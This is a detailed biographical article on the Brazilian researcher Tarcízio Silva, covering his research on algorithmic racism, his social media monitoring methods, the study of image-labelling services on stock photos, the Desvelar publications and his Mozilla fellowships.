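# Tarcízio Silva: Brazilian researcher of algorithmic racism and digital rights

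## Training in communication, social media research and the founding of IBPAD

Tarcízio Silva is a Brazilian researcher who studies racism in digital technology and takes part in the debate over how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence. His best-known work is the book *Racismo Algorítmico* (2022). The title, "algorithmic racism", is his preferred term for the way digital systems, and the trust people place in them, sort people, resources and violence along racial lines. Before he took up that subject he spent about a decade in media, advertising and commercial research on social media. His latest confirmed post is a senior fellowship in tech policy at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. He held it from 2023 to 2025, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Tech Policy* page. What post he holds in 2026, if any, is unconfirmed.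 Araújo, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, an interview with him from December 2025, give his degrees, including a doctorate from the Federal University of ABC, and name no employer. (The Silva among the interviewers is Kleber Silva, of the University of Brasília.)

### A master's degree on Facebook applications

Silva took his master's in Contemporary Communication and Culture at the Federal University of Bahia (UFBA), in Salvador. His 2012 dissertation was about what he called "social information analysis applications", small programs that collected what a user had posted on Facebook, Twitter and similar sites and turned it into something new, such as a score, a chart or a timeline. One well-known example was Klout, which rated people's influence online. Silva had been studying such software since at least 2010, when he, José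 Carlos Ribeiro and Thiago Falcão gave a conference paper on how people use it to manage the impression they make on others.

In the dissertation he settled on five things to record about any program of this kind. The first is whether it invites users to learn about themselves, compare themselves with others, publish, or show how influential they are. The second is whether it only collects data, also looks for patterns, or goes as far as classifying the user. The other three are how it displays the result, with whom the user can share it, and why it was built, whether as research, advertising or a professional service.

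In *Comunicação publicitária em aplicativos de análise de informações sociais*, Silva (2012) applied this scheme to the advertising cases and examined how they were becoming a distinct form of online advertising. He studied four corporate-sponsored applications from 2011. Virgin's First Times let users pick a Facebook friend and showed five "firsts" for the pair, including the first page both had liked and the first photo of them together. Intel's Museum of Me turned years of posts into a two-minute animated walk through a museum about the user. Sociorama, from the Brazilian computer maker Itautec, displayed statistics such as the user's most-used word on Facebook next to offers for Itautec's computers. Coca-Cola's *Você é Mais do Que Você Imagina* ("You are more than you imagine") sorted people into types such as "Popstar", "Guru" and "Controversial" and printed the result on a picture of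 a can.

He brought two bodies of theory to these programs. One was captology, the study of computers as persuasive technologies, which B. J. Fogg of Stanford University founded and named. Fogg held that a computer can persuade in three roles. As a tool, it makes an action easier or prompts it at the right moment. As a medium, it lets people try out a simulated experience, and as a social actor, it gives cues like those people give one another. Fogg had also argued that Facebook applications combined, for the first time, six ingredients of what he called mass interpersonal persuasion: an experience meant to persuade, automation, distribution through friends, a rapid cycle of adoption, a huge network of users, and measurable effects.

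The other theory was self-presentation, which Silva took chiefly from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman argued that people continually manage how they appear to others in everyday encounters. Silva applied this to social network sites, where filling in a profile, displaying a list of friends and posting day after day are ways of presenting oneself. Both theories help explain the applications, which process users' self-presentation by persuasive means.

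Silva found that users gave the advertiser both content, through their old posts, and distribution, because they wanted to show the result to friends. Getting a result took only three or four clicks. Three of the four applications let users publish it directly on a social network, while Museum of Me offered only a "like" for Intel's page and a generic post about the application. All four processed the data in complex ways, but only Coca-Cola's also classified people. Silva concluded that the format seemed to work because the platform got activity, the sponsor got attention without the intrusiveness of ordinary advertising, and users got more ways to explore and measure themselves.

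"Seemed" is the right word for that conclusion, because Silva coded screens and functions but did not interview users or count how many installed the programs or bought the product. His evidence shows how the sponsors tried to persuade people, but not whether they succeeded. He also shows strikingly little concern in the article about the data itself, mentioning privacy and surveillance as possible subjects of research on these programs but pursuing neither. Years later he took a much harder line in *Inteligência artificial responsável*, his slides for a Senate hearing on AI, where he listed psychometric manipulation and behavioural models for marketing among the uses he wanted the law to prohibit as an unacceptable risk.

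Silva also got his start as an editor at UFBA. In October 2011, the university's research group on interactions, digital technologies and society (GITS) held a two-day symposium, SIMSOCIAL, which drew about 300 people. It led to the book *Mídias sociais: saberes e representações* ("Social media: knowledge and representations"), which Silva co-edited (Ribeiro, Falcão and Silva, 2012). Its fourteen chapters, none of them by Silva, cover topics including the location service Foursquare, online role-playing games, Catholic rituals on the internet, group-buying sites and children's rights online.

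In their introduction, the three editors complained that the market produced reports and charts on social media carelessly. They wrote that researchers in the social sciences and humanities should analyse social media without making value judgements. Silva no longer holds that view. In 2025 he told Araújo and colleagues that all research and all books are political, some more sincerely than others, and he criticised academics who think their work ends with describing and diagnosing a problem.

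### IBPAD and the craft of monitoring

While studying these applications, Silva also worked in the industry that paid for them. At a Mozilla Foundation panel of fellows in early 2021, he said he had worked in media and advertising for the previous twelve years and had become an entrepreneur in social media research. That puts his start in media and advertising around 2009, before he finished his master's degree.

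Most of this work was done through the Brazilian Institute for Research and Data Analysis (IBPAD). Barbosa (2019), in *Estudando cultura e comunicação com mídias sociais*, describes it as an independent centre that does research and trains analysts in public opinion, politics, government relations and digital communication. Tonus (2017), in *Monitorar para conhecer*, names Silva and Max Stabile as its directors. Silva's remark about being an entrepreneur is consistent with his having co-founded the institute, but neither reviewer names the founders or gives a founding year, so both remain unconfirmed. It is also unclear when he left. Sesc São Paulo (2019), a cultural institution that interviewed him that September, identified him in a photo caption as IBPAD's research director. By the Mozilla panel in early 2021, he was describing the for-profit field as where he had come from.

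Much of what Silva published in these years was about social media monitoring, the collection and classification of public posts to learn what people say about a brand, a person or an issue. A bus company, for example, might use it to find out what passengers think of its line 300.

1. The analyst chooses search terms (the company's name, "line 300", a common misspelling) and a period, say one week, and collects the matching posts through the platform's API, the channel by which it lets outside software request data. The search returns 400 posts.
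2. A reading shows that 100 of them concern something else with the same number. The analyst discards these and keeps 300.
3. Each remaining post gets two codes, one for sentiment and one for theme. A post that reads "forty minutes at the stop again" gets "negative" and "lateness".
4. The analyst counts. If 180 posts are negative, and 108 of those are about lateness, then 60% of the posts are complaints and 60% of the complaints are about late buses.

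Most of the difficulty is in the third step. "Lovely, only forty minutes late today" is a complaint, but software that looks for positive words may well classify it as praise. The analyst also has to choose the categories, either by fixing them beforehand or by letting them emerge from a first reading of the posts. Social scientists call the second approach grounded theory, and one chapter of the institute's 2017 handbook recommends it. The count also describes people who posted, who are not the same group as people who ride the bus.

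Digital methods is the broader term for social research that uses the data and tools of online platforms to study society and the platforms themselves. A researcher could take the same 300 posts and draw a network, with accounts as points and replies as lines between them, to see whether the complaints come from scattered passengers or from one organised group. The researcher could also study the platform, for example to learn why some of the posts reached thousands of readers and others reached nobody. Silva's study of the four applications was already close to this second kind of work, since he examined the software rather than its users' opinions.

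### The handbooks

Silva edited the 2017 handbook *Monitoramento e pesquisa em mídias sociais* ("Monitoring and research in social media") with Stabile. Its seventeen chapters cover subjects including sentiment analysis, data collection, customer service, crisis management, ethnography, memes and election campaigns. Silva co-wrote two of them. One, with Stabile, covers the history of network analysis, its main measures and the available tools. The other, with Yuri Amaral, explains how to use monitoring data to build personas, invented people who each represent a segment of the public. Tonus, who used the book in university courses, thought that personas made this way avoid stereotyping because they are based on real profiles. Real profiles help, but this view seems too generous because someone still decides which profiles to group together and which traits the persona keeps.

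From 2011 to 2016, Silva also ran surveys of people who worked in social media intelligence in Brazil. Ana Claudia Zandavalle used them in the handbook's opening chapter to trace how these workers' training, tasks and tools had changed. She found that no product yet covered both the routine work of classifying posts and answering customers and the strategic work of dashboards and network analysis. Analysts therefore had to combine several tools and know the weak points of each, which helps explain the demand for a handbook. Their work also depended on access that platforms could change at will, and another chapter, by Marcelo Alves, dealt with how to keep extracting data from Facebook after the company changed its API.

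In 2018, Silva, Jaqueline Buckstegge and Pedro Rogedo edited a second volume, *Estudando cultura e comunicação com mídias sociais* ("Studying culture and communication with social media"). IBPAD put out an open call and published twenty articles in four areas: methods, identities, politics and the communication market. The market section is the longest. Barbosa describes the identities section as largely about Black Brazilian life online. One study follows three Black women who make videos on YouTube. Another looks at how followers of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, talk about their faith on social media, and a third looks at the Feira Cultural Preta, an annual event that promotes Black entrepreneurs. The institute was thus publishing work on race by 2018, though its focus was how Black people use social media. Silva next took up the question of how the platforms' own systems affect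 them.

### The turn of 2018

Silva dates his change of career to that same year. At the Mozilla Foundation panel, he said it happened because Brazil's population and politics were becoming "more conservative and extremist". He also said that he had grown up in a very poor community, and that the internet and social media had helped him get a degree and a career, opportunities his parents never had. For some years he therefore saw only the good that technology did. He gradually came to think that the benefits were real for individuals like himself, but that the collective effects could include more inequality and racism. In September 2019 he was still IBPAD's research director and was already giving interviews on algorithmic racism under that title.

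He told the same panel that he wanted to use the skills he had built up in industry and academic work to serve civil society organisations. He did not list those skills, but his "Timeline of Algorithmic Racism" shows one of them. Like a monitoring analyst, he collected scattered reports, sorted them and made the pattern visible. He kept the timeline for years, explaining to Araújo and colleagues that it recorded, mapped and displayed cases of algorithmic racism, and he drew on it for the 2022 book.

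The two kinds of collection support different conclusions, however. The bus company's analyst knows that 180 out of 300 posts were negative. A register of known cases has no such total, because nobody can list every time a system worked without harm or did harm that nobody reported. Researchers can use it to show that a type of failure exists and recurs in different places, but not to calculate a rate. Silva kept within that limit in his Senate slides. Drawing on his own register and an international database of AI incidents, he argued that the recorded cases were already enough to tell which kinds of use carry unacceptable harm or risk.

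## The research and the book on algorithmic racism

When Sesc São Paulo interviewed him in 2019, Silva was researching algorithmic racism as a doctoral student in Human and Social Sciences at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), a public university in Greater São Paulo. The book *Racismo Algorítmico* grew out of this research but is probably not his thesis.

Silva told Araújo and colleagues that the book was ready in October 2020, but Edições Sesc, Sesc's publishing house, did not publish it until February 2022. That month the Mozilla Foundation (2022) announced it as "based on Silva's doctoral dissertation", but also described him as a doctoral candidate. The book presumably drew on research for his unfinished dissertation. The thesis then seems to have changed subject. Oliveira and Silva (2023) gave its topic as the anti-racist regulation of AI in their author note in *Tecnologias Emergentes*.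 Silva still listed himself as a doctoral student in his Senate slides, which date from his second Mozilla fellowship, in 2023 or later. By December 2025, Araújo and colleagues were calling him a doctor. He therefore finished between 2023 and 2025, but the title of the thesis and the date of its defence remain unconfirmed.

*Racismo Algorítmico* was Silva's first book as sole author. It has six chapters and belongs to a series on digital democracy edited by the sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira. Its subjects include search engines, selfie filters, content moderation, predictive policing and credit scoring. Silva interviewed specialists for the book. Because the series was meant for readers outside universities, he told much of the story through cases that journalists, users and activists had recorded. He thinks this helped the book circulate.

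### What the term means

In the 2025 interview, Silva gave a long definition of algorithmic racism that begins with "the arrangement of technologies and sociotechnical imaginaries". A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of the future that a technology will bring, such as the belief that a city with enough cameras will be safe. By including these imaginaries, Silva treats the trust that leads a government to buy a system as part of the problem, along with the system's errors.

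He places this arrangement "in a world shaped by white supremacy". This is the clause a sceptic is most likely to reject, because it builds the explanation into the definition. Someone investigating whether racism, careless engineering or cost-cutting caused a particular failure needs to start with a more neutral term.

The arrangement produces a racial ordering of "social classification, resources and violence". Software classifies people when it labels a face as a woman's or a suspect's. It affects resources when a bank uses it to decide who gets credit, and violence when the police use it to decide whom to arrest.

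The ordering works "to the detriment of minoritised groups". "Minoritised" describes groups that lack power but are not always few in number. Roughly 56% of Brazilians identify as Black, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Tarcizio* (2022), a profile of Silva. The clause also concerns effects, and Silva had already told Sesc São Paulo in 2019 that a discriminatory technology harms such groups whatever its makers intended.

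When the book came out, Silva told the news site Brasil de Fato that people and institutions that already discriminate use algorithms to intensify exploitation. His point, he said, was not that algorithms are racist or have a will of their own. This answers the objection that the term "algorithmic racism" blames machines for what people do, but it leaves open who is responsible in a given case: the programmer, the company that sold the system or the police force that bought it.

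Silva calls algorithmic racism an additional layer of structural racism, which is racism understood as a product of how institutions, the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another, and not only of individual prejudice. In his Brazilian example, soap operas leave out Black characters, few Black women sit in parliament, and universities have long been closed to most of the population. He argues that these exclusions reinforce one another, since each affects whom the public sees as a full human being, a credible politician or an expert. Anti-racist movements have therefore fought exclusion in several areas at once. Silva worries that when an automated system takes over some of these decisions and its sellers present it as neutral, people lose opportunities to object.

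### The thinkers behind it

Silva adopted the term rather than coining it, and he names Syed Mustafa Ali as one of the first to formulate it. Ali argues that the Western picture of the technological future depends on demonising a colonial Other, such as Black people or Islam, so that one path of development looks like the only one possible. The attention to imaginaries in Silva's definition fits this argument closely.

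Silva takes from the American sociologist Ruha Benjamin the idea of a carceral imagination, the tendency to turn to surveillance and punishment when deciding what technology is for. Benjamin also called on scholars to study technology from a race-critical perspective in every part of life that carceral thinking affects, and Silva says this call guides his research.

The philosopher Charles Mills described a "racial contract", an unspoken agreement that treats white people as full persons and others as less. With it comes what he called an epistemology of ignorance, a pattern of not knowing that leaves white people unable to understand the world they made. Silva reads Mills together with the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro, who writes about epistemicide, the destruction of a people's knowledge and of their standing as knowers. He uses both to explain why so many people, including workers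 harmed by algorithmic systems, still believe these systems are efficient.

Silva added the concept of "double opacity", which he defined in *Visão computacional e racismo algorítmico* (Silva, 2020) as how dominant ways of talking hide both the social side of technology and the importance of race. Someone with a complaint about racist software has to get past both the company, which can say that its software is only mathematics, and people who can say that race is a settled matter because they think of their country as a racial democracy.

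### Why he finds "bias" too narrow

Algorithmic bias usually means systematically unfair output towards a group. Silva prefers the term "racism" because, as he told the Mozilla Foundation, it covers the technology, the data people feed into it, and how deeply society relies on and trusts it.

A camera at a station photographs every passing face. Software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for wanted people, and alerts the police when two lists are similar enough. Suppose 40,000 Black and 10,000 white passengers use the station each day, and none of them is wanted. If the software wrongly matches 3 in every 1,000 Black passengers and 1 in every 1,000 white passengers, the police get 120 false alerts a day about Black people and 10 about white people.

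Engineers now retrain the software on more Black faces and bring both rates to 1 in 1,000. This removes the bias, in the sense of unequal error rates, but the police still get 40 false alerts about Black passengers and 10 about white ones, because someone decided to put the camera in that station. If the city puts cameras only in stations like this one, its Black residents will bear most of the system's mistakes, even though the error rate is the same for both groups.

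The retraining also spared 80 Black passengers a day from a false alert, which is a good argument for keeping the narrower term. Engineers can measure bias and reduce it. Silva reported real evidence of this in his 2020 article. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial face analysis from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, and found that it failed far more often on darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji checked again in 2019, Microsoft and IBM had narrowed the gap. (Silva wrote that the first pair had also built a more accurate system than the companies'. In fact they had built a balanced set of photographs for testing such systems.)

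Better data can fix part of the problem, but Silva's argument rests on the part it can't fix. He quoted Raji and Buolamwini's own warning that facial analysis can still be abused even when the gaps in accuracy shrink. He objects to facial recognition in public spaces even where it works, because it can become "a tool for incarcerating people". By 2025 he doubted whether repairing such systems was the right aim. He told Araújo and colleagues that perhaps nobody needs an anti-racist ChatGPT and the billions spent on such products should go to librarians, curators, artists and teachers.

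### The recorded cases

Silva's main evidence is his collection of cases. A table in the 2020 article lists nine from 2009 to 2019, all involving computer vision, the branch of computing that interprets images. In the earliest, a video filmed in a shop showed an HP computer tracking a white woman's face but not a Black man's. HP blamed the background lighting. In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of the Black programmer Jacky Alciné and his girlfriend "gorillas". Three years later, *Wired* journalists found that Google had dealt with this by removing the label "gorilla".

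The photo app FaceApp had a filter that was supposed to make selfies more attractive and did so partly by lightening people's skin. Its chief executive called this an unfortunate side effect of the neural network, caused by the training data. Silva argued that somebody chose the data and that the excuse avoids responsibility for that choice. The case counts against the criticism that his term absolves people of responsibility, since it was the company that blamed the technology.

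Silva attributed eight of the nine cases to the same two technical causes, insufficient data and a lack of testing. Both are plausible, but he mostly judged the companies' own failures without access to their training data or test records. The ninth case was an app from the company Kairos that told users what percentage Black, white, Asian, Hispanic or "other" they were. He blamed that failure on a set of racial categories made for the United States.

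One entry in the table overstates its source by listing self-driving cars as more likely to run over Black people. In the source study, researchers tested eight image-recognition systems and found that the systems could be about 5% less accurate at detecting people with dark skin. That is a good reason to worry about collisions, but the researchers did not measure them.

Such a register cannot yield a rate of harm, but in 2020 Silva called the known cases a small part of the problem. In 2025 he said that those in the book were a tiny slice of the violence that companies such as Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and IBM cause. He also cited a count of papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017, where papers on new models outnumbered studies of existing ones by ten to one. He is probably right that many cases go unrecorded, but he is guessing when he calls the recorded share tiny.

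### Sixteen thousand stock photographs

To find out how common an error is, researchers need to count how often it occurs in a fixed set of images. Silva came close to this in *APIs de Visão Computacional* (2020), a study with André Mintz, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, and six other researchers. They tested three commercial services that attach descriptive labels to pictures: Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft Azure Computer Vision and IBM Watson Visual Recognition.

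They searched two stock-photo sites, Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, for "Brazilian", "Nigerian", "Austrian" and "Portuguese", and collected 2,000 images per word from each site, for a total of 16,000. They ran every image through all three services and counted how many different labels came back.

| Service | Austrian | Brazilian | Nigerian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 317 | 561 | 485 | 501 |
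| IBM | 1,632 | 2,044 | 1,846 | 1,991 |
| Google | 2,037 | 2,170 | 1,145 | 1,992 |

Microsoft's service described the same pictures with far fewer labels than the other two. Google's used about half as many for the Nigerian images as for the Brazilian ones. Less variety in the Nigerian images could explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it, since IBM's service used 90% as many labels for them as for the Brazilian ones.

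The team then drew networks of images and labels, much as Silva had taught monitoring analysts to draw networks of accounts. Food, nature and people formed clusters for all four nationalities. Each also had its own cluster: carnival for Brazil, tiles for Portugal, the city for Austria and money for Nigeria. These clusters reflect what photographers think will sell as much as they reflect the software.

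The researchers found the errors when they looked at small groups of pictures. For the *pastel de nata*, a Portuguese custard tart, Google's service returned "custard tart", IBM's "Yorkshire pudding" and Microsoft's "doughnut". Google's also repeatedly labelled Black women with tightly curled hair or turbans "wig", and it labelled the turbans of women from Bahia "Dastar", the turban that Sikhs wear. In his own article, Silva suggested that the "wig" labels arose because the training images had included many white people wearing afro wigs as fancy dress, but he could not check this because the companies treat their systems as black boxes.

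The "wig" finding is strong evidence that this kind of failure occurs. The label is wrong, it came up consistently, and it equates a common type of Black hair with a costume. The team did not report how many Black women got the label, or how often white women with big curly hair got it too, so the study cannot show how large the disparity was. Silva and colleagues acknowledged other limits. A few prolific photographers may have skewed the Nigerian and Austrian sets, and none of the companies publishes its full list of labels, so outsiders can learn what a service can recognise only by testing it.

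### The Michael B. Jordan case

The famous case of the American actor Michael B. Jordan is probably not an example of algorithmic racism. The Mozilla Foundation wrote in its profile of Silva that in January 2022 a facial recognition program had wrongly identified Jordan as a suspect in a mass shooting in Brazil, and it blamed the program's poor ability to tell Black faces apart.

Día Día's *Michael B. Jordan aparecía como sospechoso de una masacre en Brasil*, a report from Panama, however, describes a police photo identification and does not mention any software. According to the report, gunmen killed five people on a football pitch in Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, on Christmas Day 2021. The police used three photographs, including one of Jordan, to have a suspect identified, and the procedure led to the arrest of a 17-year-old. They confirmed that they had used Jordan's picture, said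 that this was not their routine and promised not to do it again. The report adds that investigators sometimes include pictures of famous people to test whether a witness is credible.

In the legal study *O reconhecimento de pessoas como fonte de injustiças criminais*, Ramos (2023) also discussed the case among the problems of identification by witnesses and photographs. On this evidence, Jordan's face was in a police photo line-up, and Mozilla's account is most likely wrong. The mistake seems to be Mozilla's own, as the profile does not quote Silva on the case, which happened more than a year after he had finished the book.

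Photo line-ups do serious harm without any algorithm. The Brazilian Report (2022) described a review of 242 court cases in Rio de Janeiro that involved photographic identification. Of the 342 defendants, 64% were Black. A public defender complained that victims often see just one picture, sometimes in low resolution or on a phone. This fits Silva's view that the racism comes before the software. Anyone who collects cases of algorithmic racism also risks including photo line-ups by mistake, because a story about a Black man, a photograph and the police can easily turn into one about facial recognition as people retell it.

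### Reception

Araújo and colleagues introduce *Racismo Algorítmico* as the first book on algorithmic racism published in Brazil. In their abstract, they call it one of the first critical treatments of the subject there, which is the safer claim. They also call it "seminal", but they are not neutral judges, since they were interviewing Silva for a journal issue on algorithmic racism.

The spread of the term is better evidence of the book's influence, and later academic work cites the book for it. In the introduction to *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil*, Tarcízio Silva and Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva (2024) wrote that discussion of algorithmic racism and discriminatory bias was already common in Brazil. Tarcízio Silva was therefore partly describing the success of his own work. The two credited the wider recognition of the problem to well-known cases, research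 and civil society, and the book was only one contribution among these.

The harshest criticism of the book has come from Silva himself. Asked in 2025 what he would change in a new edition, he said the original had been too mild about which reactions were possible and desirable. He pointed to Donald Trump's return to power, technology companies' part in what he calls genocide by Israel, and lobbying against AI regulation in Brazil. He now thinks a more radical view may be necessary, even if it seems far removed from more immediate options such as trying to influence legislation.

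## Desvelar and the first Mozilla fellowship: publishing, lesson plans and a survey

As a master's student in Salvador, Bahia, Silva noticed that his coursework included very few works by Black scholars, although the state has one of Brazil's largest populations of African descent. He told the Mozilla Foundation that this "perceived lack of reference" had been his biggest challenge. He said the works existed but had been "invisiblized".

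He has a good case. The early studies of race and technology that he named to Araújo and colleagues include *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) and *Technicolor* (2001), both published at least a decade before he finished his dissertation. Both are in English, so a Brazilian course could have missed them because they lacked a translation. That would not explain leaving out Brazilian thinkers such as the geographer Milton Santos, who came from Bahia himself.

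Silva started Desvelar ("to unveil"), a project that publishes writing by young people of colour about technology. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois inspired him, and the name probably alludes to the veil, Du Bois's image for the barrier between Black Americans and the white world. The founding date is unconfirmed, but Desvelar was active by 2020.

### The two edited volumes

That year Desvelar was the academic curator of Silva's *Comunidades, Algoritmos e Ativismos Digitais* (2020) ("Communities, algorithms and digital activisms"), a collection of fourteen chapters by eighteen authors. The São Paulo publisher LiteraRUA published it with support from IBPAD. In his introduction, Silva recalled researchers who had claimed that people would leave race, gender and class behind when they went online. He pointed out that they belonged to the small minority who had internet access, and that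 white supremacists were already planning in the 1990s to use the internet to expand worldwide. He wanted the book to fill gaps in what students in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries could read.

The translations probably did the most to fill those gaps. Silva and Vinícius Silva translated foreign texts that had never appeared in Portuguese, including the article by Ruha Benjamin that he says guides his research. One of Benjamin's examples, taken from the historian Lundy Braun, is the spirometer, which measures how well a person's lungs work. Lung specialists long believed that racial groups differ in lung capacity, and correcting for race became so normal that the device has a button for it. If doctors expect less of a Black patient's lungs, they may read a poor result as normal. In 1999 the world's largest maker of insulation, facing a lawsuit by 15,000 workers who had handled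 asbestos, relied on this correction, which made it harder for Black workers to qualify for compensation. The correction was already standard practice, so using it didn't require any hostility towards them.

Several other chapters are about Africa. Abeba Birhane criticises the idea that companies can "mine" the continent for data, and Seyram Avle follows Ghanaians who trained abroad and came home to work in technology. Femi Ololade Alamu, Halleluyah Aworinde and Walter Isharufe compare computer science with Ifá, a Yoruba system of divination. Ifá has 256 figures, called odus. Each consists of eight single or double marks, so there is one odu for each value of an eight-digit binary number. Silva wrote that Ifá predates typical computing processes and has parallels with them. Both points are fair, but they do not mean that modern computing descends from Ifá.

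Fernanda Carrera's chapter, one of the Brazilian ones, closely resembles Silva's own study of stock photographs. She searched three image banks for words such as "boss", "secretary" and "poverty" and examined the race of the people in the results. She studied the sites' own search engines, not image-labelling software. Another Brazilian chapter, by Larisse Pontes Gomes, is about online groups in which Black women support one another as they stop straightening their hair.

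The rapper Emicida wrote a preface. He recalled that someone working on his project had asked him, during a trip through Africa, what Africa had to do with technology. He replied in the preface that no social network yet connects people as effectively as a drum.

Silva created Desvelar for young writers, but some of the book's contributors were already established, such as Benjamin, who was then an associate professor at Princeton. This mix suits a book meant to supply missing references, since students need established authors to cite as well as a place to publish.

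The second volume, *Griots e tecnologias digitais* ("Griots and digital technologies"), came out in 2023. Griots are West African storytellers and musicians who preserve a community's history. Silva edited the book with Thiane Neves Barros, and IBPAD and Desvelar published it as a PDF. Four of its seventeen authors, including both editors, had also written for the 2020 collection.

### Milton Santos and the platforms

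In his dissertation, Silva had used the theories of Fogg and Goffman to explain Facebook applications. For a chapter in the 2023 book, he and Taís Oliveira, a fellow doctoral student at UFABC, instead relied heavily on a lecture that Milton Santos gave in 1992, when hardly anyone in Brazil was online. They asked what the lecture could explain about platforms and artificial intelligence. They also linked the growing interest in thinkers like Santos to policies that had opened universities to more Brazilians, including the 2012 law on quotas.

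Santos argued that people had once changed nature to survive but now did so for economic gain, and that the resulting technology was then presented to them as supernatural. Oliveira and Silva saw this in the case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google suspended in 2022 after he said that its language model LaMDA was conscious. They thought he was wrong, and that the belief in autonomous machines serves capital by hiding the workers whose labour the machines depend on. However, the example fits their argument poorly, because Google publicly rejected Lemoine's claim even though, by their account, it stood to gain from the belief.

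They also took up Santos's argument that fear used to come from nature, but that the media now produce a permanent and general fear. Oliveira and Silva applied this to Brazilian television programmes about crime, which they believe build support for surveillance and harsher laws. They drew on a video by Thiago Torres, a YouTuber known as Chavoso da USP, citing him as a thinker alongside professors. They also cited Paulo Victor Melo, who found that 17 of the 26 mayors elected in state capitals in 2020 had proposed using digital technology in public security. His count doesn't show that television was the reason for these proposals.

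Santos's ideas are most useful for understanding work. He thought that work was becoming less local and its value harder to see, because people encountered only disconnected parts of a worldwide system. This describes platform work well, since a delivery rider, for example, sees the next address and the fee but not how the company's software arrived at either. Oliveira and Silva reported that 32 million Brazilians had registered with digital apps for work, though this presumably includes many people who use them only occasionally.

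The passages Oliveira and Silva quoted from Santos are about companies, states and classes. They needed other writers, such as the American sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, to argue that platforms also exploit people by race. Cottom's term "predatory inclusion" describes schemes that offer marginalised people a chance to advance, but on terms that exploit them. Their example was Free Basics, which gives poor users free internet access to only a few services, and so strengthens Facebook and its partners. Oliveira and Silva accurately called their chapter initial notes. They showed that a Brazilian theory from 1992 can make sense of later events, but did not test it against rival explanations.

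### The Tech and Society fellowship

Between the two books, Silva held his first Mozilla fellowship, in the Tech and Society programme, which placed technologists in civil society organisations to help them use technology and respond to the harm it causes. The Ford Foundation's *Reimagining tech and social justice in the Global South* presents the programme as part of the foundation's investment in public interest technology, a field modelled on public interest law. Ford supported the fellowships financially, and the ten fellows went to organisations it already funded. How Ford and Mozilla divided the costs is unconfirmed.

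Mozilla's dates for this fellowship conflict. Hanan Elmasu, the Mozilla Foundation's director of fellowships, said at its panel in early 2021 that the programme had launched in 2019 and that the two-year placements had begun in September 2020. A call for applications from the Mozilla Foundation (2023) gives 2020 as the launch year. The biography on the Mozilla Foundation's *Tarcizio Silva* page lists him as both a 2021 Tech and Society fellow and a 2021 senior fellow in tech policy, but also places the first post before the second. The simplest explanation is that Mozilla and Ford started the programme in 2019 and the fellows started work in 2020. Silva therefore probably held this fellowship from about September 2020 to September 2022, before the senior fellowship of 2023 to 2025.

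Each fellow first agreed a two-year plan with their host. In Nairobi, the security engineer Brian Obilo worked with the Katiba Institute on protecting human rights defenders. In Lebanon, Jessica Chemali used data science to make complex laws easier for the public to follow. Silva went to Ação Educativa, a human rights organisation in São Paulo, where he worked mainly on research and education.

He told the panel he had learned from how his host organisation combined research, advocacy and teaching. It treated racial justice as a goal for its own staff and management as well as its campaigns, and was surveying how other Brazilian organisations did the same.

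### Lesson plans for ages 6 to 17

Silva came to think that civil society organisations were overlooking public school teachers, who could see how misinformation about technology, racism and democracy spread among young people. Many of these teachers had pupils with no internet access at home, or even at school. One told Silva that when he asked his pupils about technology, most said they hardly used any, because they had no smartphone or computer of their own. The teacher then talked to them about woodworkers, whose accumulated skill is also a technology. The exercise needs no equipment and lets a class discuss who makes technology and whose knowledge counts.

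Silva and Ação Educativa invited teachers across Brazil to propose lesson plans on racial equality in digital technology for pupils aged 6 to 17. They planned to select 35 and publish them online for any teacher to use free of charge. The selection had not yet taken place when the Mozilla Foundation described the project in 2022. It is unconfirmed how many plans were eventually published or whether schools used them.

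### The survey of 113 Black technologists

During the fellowship, Silva also brought together Black Brazilians who worked on technology. For the online Mozilla Festival in March 2021, he and the computer scientist Nina da Hora organised a session of five-minute talks by activists and researchers from several Brazilian cities. The session's programme entry, *Antiblack Racism, Technology and AI in Brazil* (2021), states the hope that it would strengthen ties between the speakers' organisations.

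Da Hora was also one of the fourteen people who worked with Silva on a survey published that November. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Anti-Racist Priorities on Technology and Society* (2021), the group wanted to know where Black specialists agreed and disagreed about racial justice and digital technology, and what they considered most urgent. The group approached peers, people whose work they admired and new contacts, and 113 Black technologists across Brazil responded. They answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories by hand, much as a monitoring analyst codes posts.

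Mozilla's summary ranks the leading categories but gives no percentages:

1. The destruction, invisibility and erasure of Black, Afrocentric and anti-racist contributions to technology.
2. A lack of diversity and inclusion.
3. Artificial intelligence and the spread of algorithms.
4. Surveillance and violence by the state, particularly facial recognition by the police.

Silva described the first result more simply to the Mozilla Foundation, saying that respondents felt Black people in Brazil are not heard when they talk about technology. He said this surprised him, although he had started Desvelar because of much the same problem.

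Two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker help explain why the respondents might put this ahead of police cameras. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker too little credit, and hermeneutical marginalisation occurs when a group has little say in the concepts a society uses to understand itself. Juliane Cintra de Oliveira, who coordinates Ação Educativa's technology project, TECLA, and also worked on the survey, applied both ideas to Black Brazilian activism in *A experiência das iniciativas Cyberxirê e AqualtuneLab* (2023). If officials do not believe a Black engineer who warns them about facial recognition, or cannot understand the warning because they have no concept of algorithmic racism, they are likely to buy the cameras anyway. Being heard is therefore a condition for solving the other problems on the list.

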